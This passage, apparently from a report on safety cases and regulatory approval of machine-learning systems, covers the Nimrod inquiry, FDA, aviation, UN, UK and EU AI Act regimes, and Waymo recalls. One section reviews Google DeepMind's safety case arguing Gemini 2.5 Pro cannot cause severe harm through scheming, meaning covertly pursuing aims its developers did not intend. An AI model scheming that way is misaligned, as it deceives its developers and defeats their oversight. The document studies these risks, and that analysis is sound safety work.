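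Some doubts remain open, such as the one about an attacker who defeats both sensors. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) expect a finished case for a safety-critical system to contain open defeaters only where someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. By that standard, the shuttle's case is weak on one point, because nobody can quantify the risk of an attack on both sensors. The team can still assess how severe the harm would be and what equipment an attacker would need. Because the risk is unquantified, the risk owner should be cautious, perhaps approving two shuttles instead of twenty.

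### Nimrod, and Leveson's objection

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers.

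The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left over 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. A careful safety case might have led engineers to the design flaws behind the fire in time to correct them. A company whose detector had worked for years without an attack could easily make the same assumption.

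In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and read ambiguous results in its favour. Engineers who set out to show that the same system is *unsafe* would look for different evidence and interpret the same results differently. She wants engineers to start from the possible harm and work out how it could happen.

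This criticism applies especially to machine learning. Models are accurate on ordinary inputs, so there are always plenty of favourable test results to cite. A failed attack is also easy to present as proof of strength.

Independent people can review the case, provided they have the time, the access and the will to object. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. A client who wants a real review should pay for the hours it takes and ask to see the objections.

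A better reply is to use Leveson's approach within the safety case. Reviewers can write a counter-case, which argues from evidence that the system should not be deployed. For the shuttle, a second team might spend a month trying to hide a dummy from both sensors, with a reward for success. The developers would have to answer whatever that team found. This reduces the bias but probably doesn't remove it, because the developers still decide which answers are good enough unless someone else has the final say.

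Data collected in service are a further check on the safety case, since they do not depend on what the developers hoped to find. The shuttle company could count how often the scanner stops a shuttle for a person the camera model missed. Each of these stops is a failure of the model that hurt nobody. If the safety case assumed ten a year and there are ten in the first month, part of the argument is wrong. But a new kind of attack may hurt someone before it appears in the data.

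### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Nobody knows how to prove that a model has no such aims, so the company argued that this one could not cause severe harm even if it had them. Simplified, the reasoning was:

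1. To cause severe harm, the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. In tests, it lacked at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm.

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case in 2026, with six people spending about a day a week on it for three months. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so they looked for evidence against the premises. Against the first, they cited the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers, and a 2012 error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents that involved no stealth, so they provide little evidence about what a scheming model would need. But they count against the case's top claim, which covered severe harm of every kind.

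On the second premise, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in actual use. DeepMind had listed some defeaters itself, but had not estimated the risks they posed or explained why those risks were acceptable.

The reviewers also found no quantitative targets for reducing risk and no summary of the residual risk. Without a target, a risk owner cannot tell whether weak evidence is good enough. The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, such as losses above $1 billion. They reviewed only what DeepMind had published, and it was unclear whether the company had used the safety case to approve the model or had written it as research. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the safety case and said the gaps reflected the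 state of the field.

Like the argument for the shuttle, this one replaces a claim that nobody can prove with a claim about what happens if the worst is true. The shuttle's argument rests on a scanner and brakes that engineers can test thousands of times, whereas DeepMind's rests on the model lacking certain abilities. The reviewers point out that developers are working to add some of these abilities because they make a model more useful. An argument of this kind therefore needs an expiry date. DeepMind's covered the model's immediate successors for four months, but the reviewers wanted measurable conditions that would end it sooner.

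### Starting the case before the system exists

Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for the most advanced AI models have drifted away from the engineering practice that inspired them. Many of these cases argue that a finished model is safe because tests have found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the argument. They want AI developers to identify hazards first, remove those they can, reduce the others and record who accepted the remaining risk. Otherwise the safety case may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

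One of the three, Ibrahim Habli, also helped to write AMLAS, so this advice comes from people who believe in the method. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases can distort people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply answers a complaint about badly made safety cases, but it does not show that good ones prevent accidents.

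Their examples also show how hard the last step is. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming in tests from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and suggest that the developer could accept the rest as residual risk. But that rate covers only the chance of failure, and the risk owner would also need estimates of exposure, detection and harm.

The advice to start the safety case early is particularly important when a weakness has no fix. The first step in safety engineering is to remove the hazard, and for a model that anyone can fool, this often means giving the decision to something other than the model. The shuttle company can choose a scanner, separate wiring and a low speed while it is still designing the vehicle. A team that starts its safety case after the vehicle is built may be able to change only the wording of its safety claim.

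## Getting approval in medicine, aviation and road transport, and under the EU AI Act

A safety case may convince a company's own board, but many products also need a regulator's permission before anyone can use them. Nobody knows how to build a model that withstands every attack, so regulators have to ask for something else. Medical regulators mostly want evidence that the model is accurate on patients. Aviation authorities want to know how engineers built and checked the system, and road authorities increasingly want a safety case. In the United States, however, a carmaker needs no federal approval before it starts selling cars.

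### Routes to the US medical market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI before it goes on sale. The evidence it requires depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar device is already on the market.

| Route | Devices | What the maker must show | Clinical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low to moderate risk, similar to an existing device | That the device is substantially equivalent to the existing one | Often limited, for example to stored scans |
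| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given suitable controls | Frequently required |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, from the device's own evidence | Typically required |

An industry guide, *FDA guidance on AI in medical devices*, estimates that 96 to 97 percent of authorised AI devices took the 510(k) route and under 1 percent went through premarket approval. Most medical AI is therefore authorised because it resembles an earlier product, and that comparison does little to expose a weakness both products share. For example, a new model can be as easy to fool with a slightly altered image as the older one and still count as equivalent.

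A De Novo review can require much more. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a specialist. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where it caught about 87 percent of those with disease serious enough to refer and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. It also rejects photographs of poor quality, a simple fallback for some of the inputs it can't handle. The trial is good evidence of how the system performs on ordinary patients at similar clinics, but it did not test the system against attacks.

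The FDA addressed attacks more directly in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, from design to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). In the cybersecurity section, the FDA asks makers to consider threats such as poisoned training data and inputs altered to mislead the model, but it sets no minimum for robust accuracy.

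The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when Chen (2026) explained it to manufacturers in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if resources permit. Even the final version would not bind manufacturers, although most have good reason to follow their reviewers' recommendations.

### Changing a model after clearance

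A manufacturer that retrains a model would often need a new FDA submission. To avoid this, it can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what risks they bring. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory staff. A further version followed in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance applies to all three routes and sets out when a change still needs a new submission.

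Suppose a company sells a model that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new brands of scanner, as long as the model still catches at least 90 percent of cases and its false alarm rate rises by no more than one percentage point. The company could release any version that passed these tests. If the FDA had cleared the model only for adults, the company could not use the plan to start selling it for children.

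The plan might also block a change meant to make the model more resistant to attack. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by roughly eight percentage points on the image benchmarks that Bunzel analysed, and a loss of that size would probably fail the company's own test. For a model on a well-protected hospital network, rejecting the change may be right, since the lower accuracy would affect every patient and the attack may never come. A company that wants to accept this loss should say so in its plan, so that the FDA can decide whether the added security is worth the missed cases.

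### Why aviation's software rules do not fit

Civil aviation relies on a guideline called DO-178C, under which engineers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test each one. The most critical software must also pass a coverage test. Suppose a program should sound a warning if the aircraft is low *and* its wheels are up. Three tests are enough:

| Low? | Wheels up? | Warning? |
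|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |

Each of the other tests changes one condition from the first test and gives a different result, which shows that both conditions affect the result. If some code never runs during testing, engineers know that they have missed a test or that the code serves no requirement.

Neither check works well for a neural network. The NASA researcher Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, attributes this to the lack of an "actionable specification", a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to test against. Training examples are a poor substitute for one. The coverage test is easy to pass but provides little assurance, because a network performs much the same arithmetic on every image. A few photographs can run nearly all of its code without showing how it will handle the next one.

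Goodloe notes that resistance to small changes in an input is one of the few properties of a network that engineers can specify exactly, which helps explain why so many researchers study it. Some people have suggested examining and licensing a learned system as if it were a pilot. Goodloe replies that human licences also depend on age, maturity and sometimes years of supervised practice, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a model.

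The outlook is much better for tasks that engineers can already do with conventional systems. A collision avoidance system, for example, takes only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, and engineers can check a network's advice against a conventional system's. A monitor can also check that a learned autopilot stays inside a permitted area. Neither approach helps with a network that detects obstacles on a runway, because no conventional system does this well enough to serve as a reference.

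### What aviation will admit first

Regulators and manufacturers are writing new rules to fill the gap. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard for machine learning would need to contain. SAE, an engineering standards body, is now writing that standard, ED-324/ARP6983, with its European counterpart EUROCAE. The joint committee's August 2025 presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date. However, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still lists the standard as under development.

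The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing, and proposes to start with lower-risk uses and build on the experience. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) put a proposal on AI trustworthiness out for consultation in November 2025. EASA's approach begins with systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. Together with the work on the joint standard, these documents suggest the following order:

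| | Admitted first | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Advising or assisting a pilot or controller | Acting where nobody can step in |
| Learning | A model fixed before approval | A model that keeps learning in service |
| Training | Labelled examples | Trial and error, known as reinforcement learning |
| Task | One with an exact specification, such as collision avoidance | Critical perception in open surroundings |

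Much remains to be done in aviation. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a report on information security for aviation AI as due at the end of 2026, and one on reinforcement learning in mid-2027. In earlier guidance, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model may operate and to address security threats specific to AI. None of this gives an applicant a way to prove that a camera model will withstand attack.

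Until the standard is ready, an applicant can try to agree special conditions with the authority for a single design. Engineers must repeat the safety analysis whenever the system changes, so a company can't send a retrained model to aircraft in service before doing so. This is slow, but aviation authorities have an excellent safety record to protect, and the conventional system that the model would replace usually works already.

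### Self-certification in the United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles already on sale and order a recall if it finds a defect. A company needs an exemption if its vehicle lacks required equipment such as mirrors, but no federal standard sets how well driverless software must drive. A robotaxi built on an ordinary car can therefore meet every federal standard before anyone in government has assessed how it drives.

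States fill part of this gap, and California requires much more than other states. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. For a deployment permit, the manufacturer must certify that the vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their operating domain and meet current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks. A company generally needs California's approval before expanding into a new operating domain, but not for every software update within the old one.

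This system lets companies improve their cars quickly, and Waymo's record shows that a careful company can do well under it. But careless companies operate under the same rules, and federal regulators usually learn about a weakness after the vehicles are on the road, when people may already have been hurt.

### Type approval and the new UN rules

Most other large car markets use type approval, in which a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says they are built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company's procedures for controlling risk. One version of the rules is a UN Regulation for countries that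 recognise one another's type approvals, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries with self-certification can also use.

The UN Regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The guidance on interpreting the rules is also unfinished. A UN working party was still reviewing a revised version in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations.

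Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the global regulation when it was still a draft. Under that draft, a manufacturer must provide a safety case that uses evidence from test tracks, public roads and simulation to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible. Authorities can audit the company, ask for demonstrations and require more tests.

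These rules suit a product with a known weakness better than a fixed driving test would. A car could pass a fixed test with 50 clean stop signs and still misread one with a sticker on it. With a safety case, an assessor can ask what the car does after it misreads a sign. However, this check depends on the assessor's judgment, and the rules set no limit on how many such failures are acceptable, so two approval authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

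Separate UN rules cover cybersecurity (Rule 155) and software updates (Rule 156). Rule 155 is mostly about attacks on a vehicle's software, data and communications. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign alters none of these, so the manufacturer needs to deal with that attack in the safety case. Rule 156 requires the manufacturer to work out whether an update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing the update.

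### Britain's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for their use to make roads safer overall. This standard is more demanding than a comparison with the average driver. The Act also determines who is responsible when a vehicle is driving itself. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services before then.

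The Act refers to a *level* of safety, which suggests comparing a vehicle with a careful driver overall rather than in each situation. If the standard applied to each situation, almost any camera-based system would fail it because of adversarial inputs. For example, a careful driver would recognise a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but an automated vehicle might not.

Suppose that careful drivers have 1 injury crash per million miles and that an automated fleet has 0.6 when nobody attacks it. The fleet drives 50 million miles a year. It would still match the careful drivers if attacks caused this many more injury crashes each year:

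(1 − 0.6) × 50 = 20

A careful human might have avoided all 20, but the fleet would still pass the overall comparison. The statement of safety principles could close this gap by adding a few specific expectations, for instance that a vehicle approaches a junction on its map slowly enough to stop even if it detects no sign.

### Article 9 and acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act covers many industries. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems and fall mostly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

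Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which includes the 2026 amendments, sets an order of work:

1. Eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible.
2. Control the risks that the provider cannot eliminate, where appropriate.
3. Inform deployers about them and, where appropriate, train those deployers.

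The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must then be "judged to be acceptable". The article does not define how much risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider makes the judgement first, and an assessor or a court may disagree later. The first step sounds stricter than Britain's ALARP rule because it is limited by feasibility but not by cost.

Article 9 should apply even if nobody can cure a model's weakness to adversarial inputs. Its third paragraph limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information, and a provider might argue that this excludes an incurable weakness. But the limit concerns the risk that the weakness creates, which the provider can still reduce, for example by telling the deployer to keep strangers away from the camera.

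### Existing product law and the new dates

Most safety-critical products had their own EU laws before the AI Act. The Act divides these products into two groups and treats each differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that delayed the human oversight duties, moved machinery from one group to the other.

The AI Act applies alongside product law to medical devices, lifts and other products in Section A of its first annex. One assessment can cover both laws, and it is often done by a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Cars, aircraft, trains and now machinery, such as factory robots, are in Section B, so the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and must add equivalent requirements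 to the machinery law.

The amendment also redefines a safety component, which affects what counts as high-risk. The new definition covers any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and any whose failure would endanger them. Under the law's preamble, functions meant only for convenience or performance are not safety functions. But a provider cannot avoid the definition by calling a lane-keeping system a comfort feature, because a component also qualifies if its failure would be dangerous.

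The amendment delayed the other high-risk duties too.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where equivalent product law can replace some of the Act's duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed uses, including safety components in water, gas and electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in Section A products, and the latest date for the new machinery requirements |
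| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Systems already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so one early sale can exempt later copies. If a company sells its first AI-equipped surgical robot to a private hospital in July 2028, it could still sell identical robots in 2032 without meeting the requirements. It may lose the exemption if it redesigns the robot's AI model to resist a new attack. This gives the company a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed, although medical device law would still apply to both versions.

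A system that does fall under the Act needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a model keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This rule is similar to the FDA's change plans.

Medical devices may also leave the AI Act's direct scope. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* warned in September 2026 that a planned reform of medical device law could have this effect. The Commission proposed the reform in December 2025, and the European Parliament's public health committee has since approved a revised version, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband has a financial interest because it represents German testing organisations, which earn money from conformity assessments, but patients would also lose protection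 if nothing equivalent replaced the Act's robustness requirements.

### What Article 15 asks for

The European Commission's *Article 15* covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which they may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans. They must also be resilient against outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including adversarial examples.

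The sentence about outsiders is difficult because it lacks the words "as possible". If it were read literally and applied to the model alone, it would bar almost every neural network that an attacker can reach from the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes robustness here to mean that a system continues to operate as intended when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. On that view, a machine whose camera model is fooled can still comply if it stops safely, as its designers intended. This reading also fits the text better, since the duty falls on the system and the measures need only be appropriate to the risks. No court has settled this question, and the duty does not apply yet.

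Technical standards should eventually supply the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. A standard for quality management came out in 2026, but those for risk management and cybersecurity were still drafts, according to a list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality website. The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment in May. DIN says the standard will offer objective criteria for judging whether measures against adversarial examples and other attacks are adequate.

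That would be useful, because the Act has no such criteria. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a law meant for every kind of AI needs more detailed standards for robustness in particular settings. For example, an error rate that is acceptable in a model that sorts parcels would be far too high in one that guides surgery.

### What a provider can lawfully claim

Suppose that a company sells a model that examines head scans and moves suspected bleeds to the front of the queue. An attacker with access to the hospital's network could alter a scan to hide a bleed. The company has to write instructions for use, and *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) points out that these must cover the system's robustness and cybersecurity *and* their limitations. Some possible statements are much easier to defend than others:

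| Statement | Defensible? |
|---|---|
| "The model is resistant to adversarial attack." | No. One successful attack disproves it, and no known method would make it true. |
| "In March 2028 the model was right on 70 percent of 2,000 test scans under the attacks listed, with no pixel changed by more than 1 percent." | Yes, if the company adds that a stronger attack could lower the figure. |
| "The model can miss a bleed in an altered scan. It never moves a scan down the queue, and a radiologist must read every scan within an hour." | Yes, if tests confirm it and the hospital has enough radiologists. |
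| "No complete defence exists, so we have taken no measures." | No. Article 15 also asks for measures to detect, respond to and control attacks. |

The third statement is the most useful to a hospital because it describes what happens when an attack succeeds. But if managers cut staff because the model seems reliable, altered scans could wait all night and the statement would no longer be true. The company should therefore state the one-hour limit as a condition of use.

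The second statement is better for an assessor, who can repeat the test, but it can't support a claim of safety by itself, because an attacker can keep trying scans until one works. To comply with Article 15, a company would probably need both statements, together with ordinary precautions such as checking that nobody has altered a scan between the scanner and the model.

### The regimes compared

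| Regime | What the applicant shows | Unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Who checks | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Equivalence to an older device, or safety and effectiveness | Cybersecurity review, with AI threats covered in draft guidance | FDA | New submission, unless an approved plan covers the change |
| Aviation | That development and testing meet the safety requirements | Defined conditions of use and a security assessment, with standards unfinished | EASA or FAA | New safety analysis and, where needed, approval |
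| US roads | Compliance with vehicle standards that do not test driverless competence | Little at federal level; California asks for limits on the operating domain and cyber defences | The maker, then NHTSA after sale; some states issue permits | Usually the maker decides, though California must approve a new domain |
| UN type approval | A safety case and a safety management system | Fallback rules, the safety case and separate cybersecurity rules | National approval authority | Extension of approval if the update affects it |
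| UK | Safety to the level of careful and competent drivers | Depends on the safety principles | UK government | Depends on detailed rules still to come |
| EU AI Act, Section A products | Acceptable residual risk and appropriate robustness | Article 15 names adversarial examples | Often a notified body | New assessment after a substantial modification |

Of the six, only the AI Act names adversarial examples in binding law, and that duty does not yet apply. None sets a minimum robust accuracy. This is defensible, because a figure that is adequate for a system with a good fallback could be far too low for a system without one. But it leaves much to the judgement of individual reviewers, many of whom have never assessed a neural network.

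### Whether to approve a product with a known weakness

Regulators routinely approve products with known weaknesses, such as drugs with side effects and surgical implants that wear out. If a scan-sorting model gets patients with bleeds treated sooner, refusing to approve it will lead to avoidable deaths, and doctors working without it also make mistakes. When a regulator approves the model, it can require the company to disclose the weakness and limit where hospitals use it. If approval is refused, hospitals may rely on general-purpose software that nobody has assessed.

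The comparison with drugs does not hold when someone exploits a model's weakness on purpose. Publishing the weakness may well attract attacks, whereas publishing a drug's side effects does not make them more common. Every copy of the model also has the same weakness.

Suppose the model saves ten lives a year across 100 hospitals. If an attacker has to break into each hospital separately, and each attack causes two deaths before staff notice, five successful attacks a year would cancel the benefit. If all the hospitals instead send their scans to one central server, a single attack there could cause 200 deaths, so one every 20 years would cancel the benefit. The model is the same in both cases, so a regulator that tested only its accuracy would miss the difference.

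Approval can also give buyers false confidence. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, welcomes the UN rules but warns against treating them as the "definitive validation of this technology". Buyers often treat approval as such validation, and a hospital may cut back its own checks because it assumes the regulator has done them.

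The case for approval is strongest when something other than the model limits the harm, such as a radiologist who reads every scan promptly or a brake that works without the camera. The regulator can test that safeguard and make it a condition of approval. If nothing but the model prevents an attacker from causing a death, the regulator has no comparable safeguard to test and should refuse approval until the applicant adds one or gives the model a smaller role.

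## Monitoring, reporting and stopping after launch

Regulators approve a system on evidence gathered before launch, and conditions start to change soon afterwards. A hospital replaces its scanners, a road crew closes a lane, or someone publishes a new way to fool the model. The deployer has to keep checking that the system behaves as described in the safety case, and be ready to stop it if it doesn't.

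### Watching inputs, outcomes and near misses

Engineers use the word drift for a distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. They usually look for it first in the inputs, which are available at once. A common measure, the population stability index, sorts the inputs into groups and compares each group's share now, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

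If scans from a new brand of scanner rise from 10 to 30 percent of a hospital's total, the index is:

(0.3 − 0.1) × ln(0.3 / 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.9) × ln(0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.27

A population stability index above 0.25 indicates a large change, according to a rule of thumb from credit scoring. But the index measures only how much the mix of inputs has changed, so it cannot show whether the model handles a new scanner well or is failing on a group that nobody thought to count. It will also rarely reveal a deliberate attack, because one altered scan among 10,000 has almost no effect on it.

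Outcomes are better evidence, but they can arrive very late. A patient whose cancer the model missed may not return with symptoms for a year or two. In the meantime, the hospital can have a radiologist re-read a random sample of the scans that the model cleared. This check is also slow. If one cleared scan in 1,000 contains a missed cancer, a radiologist who re-reads 50 a day will find about one a month.

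Near misses, such as the campus shuttle's scanner stops, provide information sooner than injuries do because they are more common. Investigators should save the sensor data and the software version, replay the event, and search the logs for other cases with the same cause.

### Setting an alarm threshold

The deployer also has to decide how many incidents should trigger action. If incidents are independent and occur at an average rate of m a month, the chance of exactly k in one month is:

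P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Take a fleet that expects 2 incidents a month and sets its alarm at 6. By this formula, the alarm will sound falsely in under 2 percent of months. But if the true rate doubles to 4, it will sound in only about 21 percent of months. The operator would need between four and five months on average to notice the change, and about 19 incidents would happen in that time. Lower thresholds catch more and also raise more false alarms:

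| Alarm sounds at | Months with a false alarm, at 2 incidents a month | Months with an alarm, if the rate doubles to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 incidents | 14% | 57% |
| 5 incidents | 5% | 37% |
| 6 incidents | 2% | 21% |

The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. An operator can reasonably investigate a false alarm every seven months, but not suspend the service that often. It could therefore investigate at 4 incidents in a month and suspend at 6. Counting incidents over a longer period also helps detect gradual deterioration. An alarm set at 12 incidents in three months has about a 2 percent chance of sounding falsely and a 54 percent chance of catching a doubling of the incident rate.

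A single event that could easily have killed someone should be enough to stop the part of the service in which it happened, even if none of these thresholds has been reached.

The operator should write down its stop rules before launch, including what counts as an incident, who stops the system and what evidence would justify restarting it. Without written rules, a manager deciding whether to stop after several incidents can nearly always find a reason not to count one. Any threshold for the number of incidents should rise with mileage, because a fleet that doubles in size will have about twice as many incidents even if it is just as safe.

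The formula has its own weakness because incidents often come in clusters. If one badly marked road closure confuses seven cars in a night, the count jumps to 7 from a single cause. It makes sense to count causes as well as cars, although seven cars making the same mistake is still a concern.

### Why a changed model needs new evidence

Developers often respond to an incident by retraining the model on examples of the situation it got wrong. Retraining can change weights throughout the network, so the new version may also behave differently in unrelated situations. Because the earlier test results apply only to the old model, the developer has to repeat the tests before releasing the new version, replay past incidents and test it against deliberate attacks. The developer also has to recheck the runtime monitor if it relies on the network's internal representation of an image, because retraining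 changes that representation.

A software update created a fault in this way in one of Waymo's driverless fleets, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was obstructing it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Only the prediction method was new, and a test of that method alone might well have missed the problem.

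The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee approved a fix on the 30th. Waymo released it to the fleet in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case, and decided on 2 December to issue a recall. By then police had issued 12 citations, and no one had been hit. An operator can sometimes act faster by rolling back to the previous version, but this also brings back that version's faults, so the operator has to know which version is more dangerous.

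It is doubtful that the school-bus fix worked. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 illegal passes during the school year, five of them after Waymo had said an update would solve the problem. NTSB investigators are looking into further incidents in Austin in January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy.

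Waymo has replied that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That may reflect a real improvement. But a citation depends on someone recording the car and the police acting on the recording, so the absence of citations is weaker evidence than a count of every encounter with a stopped bus.

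### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

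Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it attributes the problem to its software, which sometimes failed to recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 8 June, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The company began updating their software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

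Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. The company counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

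On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates that incident to 5 November, so it was probably separate from the one on the 9th. The department also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280, where an officer had to swerve in front of it. According to Technopolis News in *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department called the driverless freeway service an imminent hazard and noted that the pattern had continued despite the earlier restriction and fixes.

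The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo said it had paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo still carries passengers on surface streets and tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To return to California's freeways, it must prove that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date for a decision.

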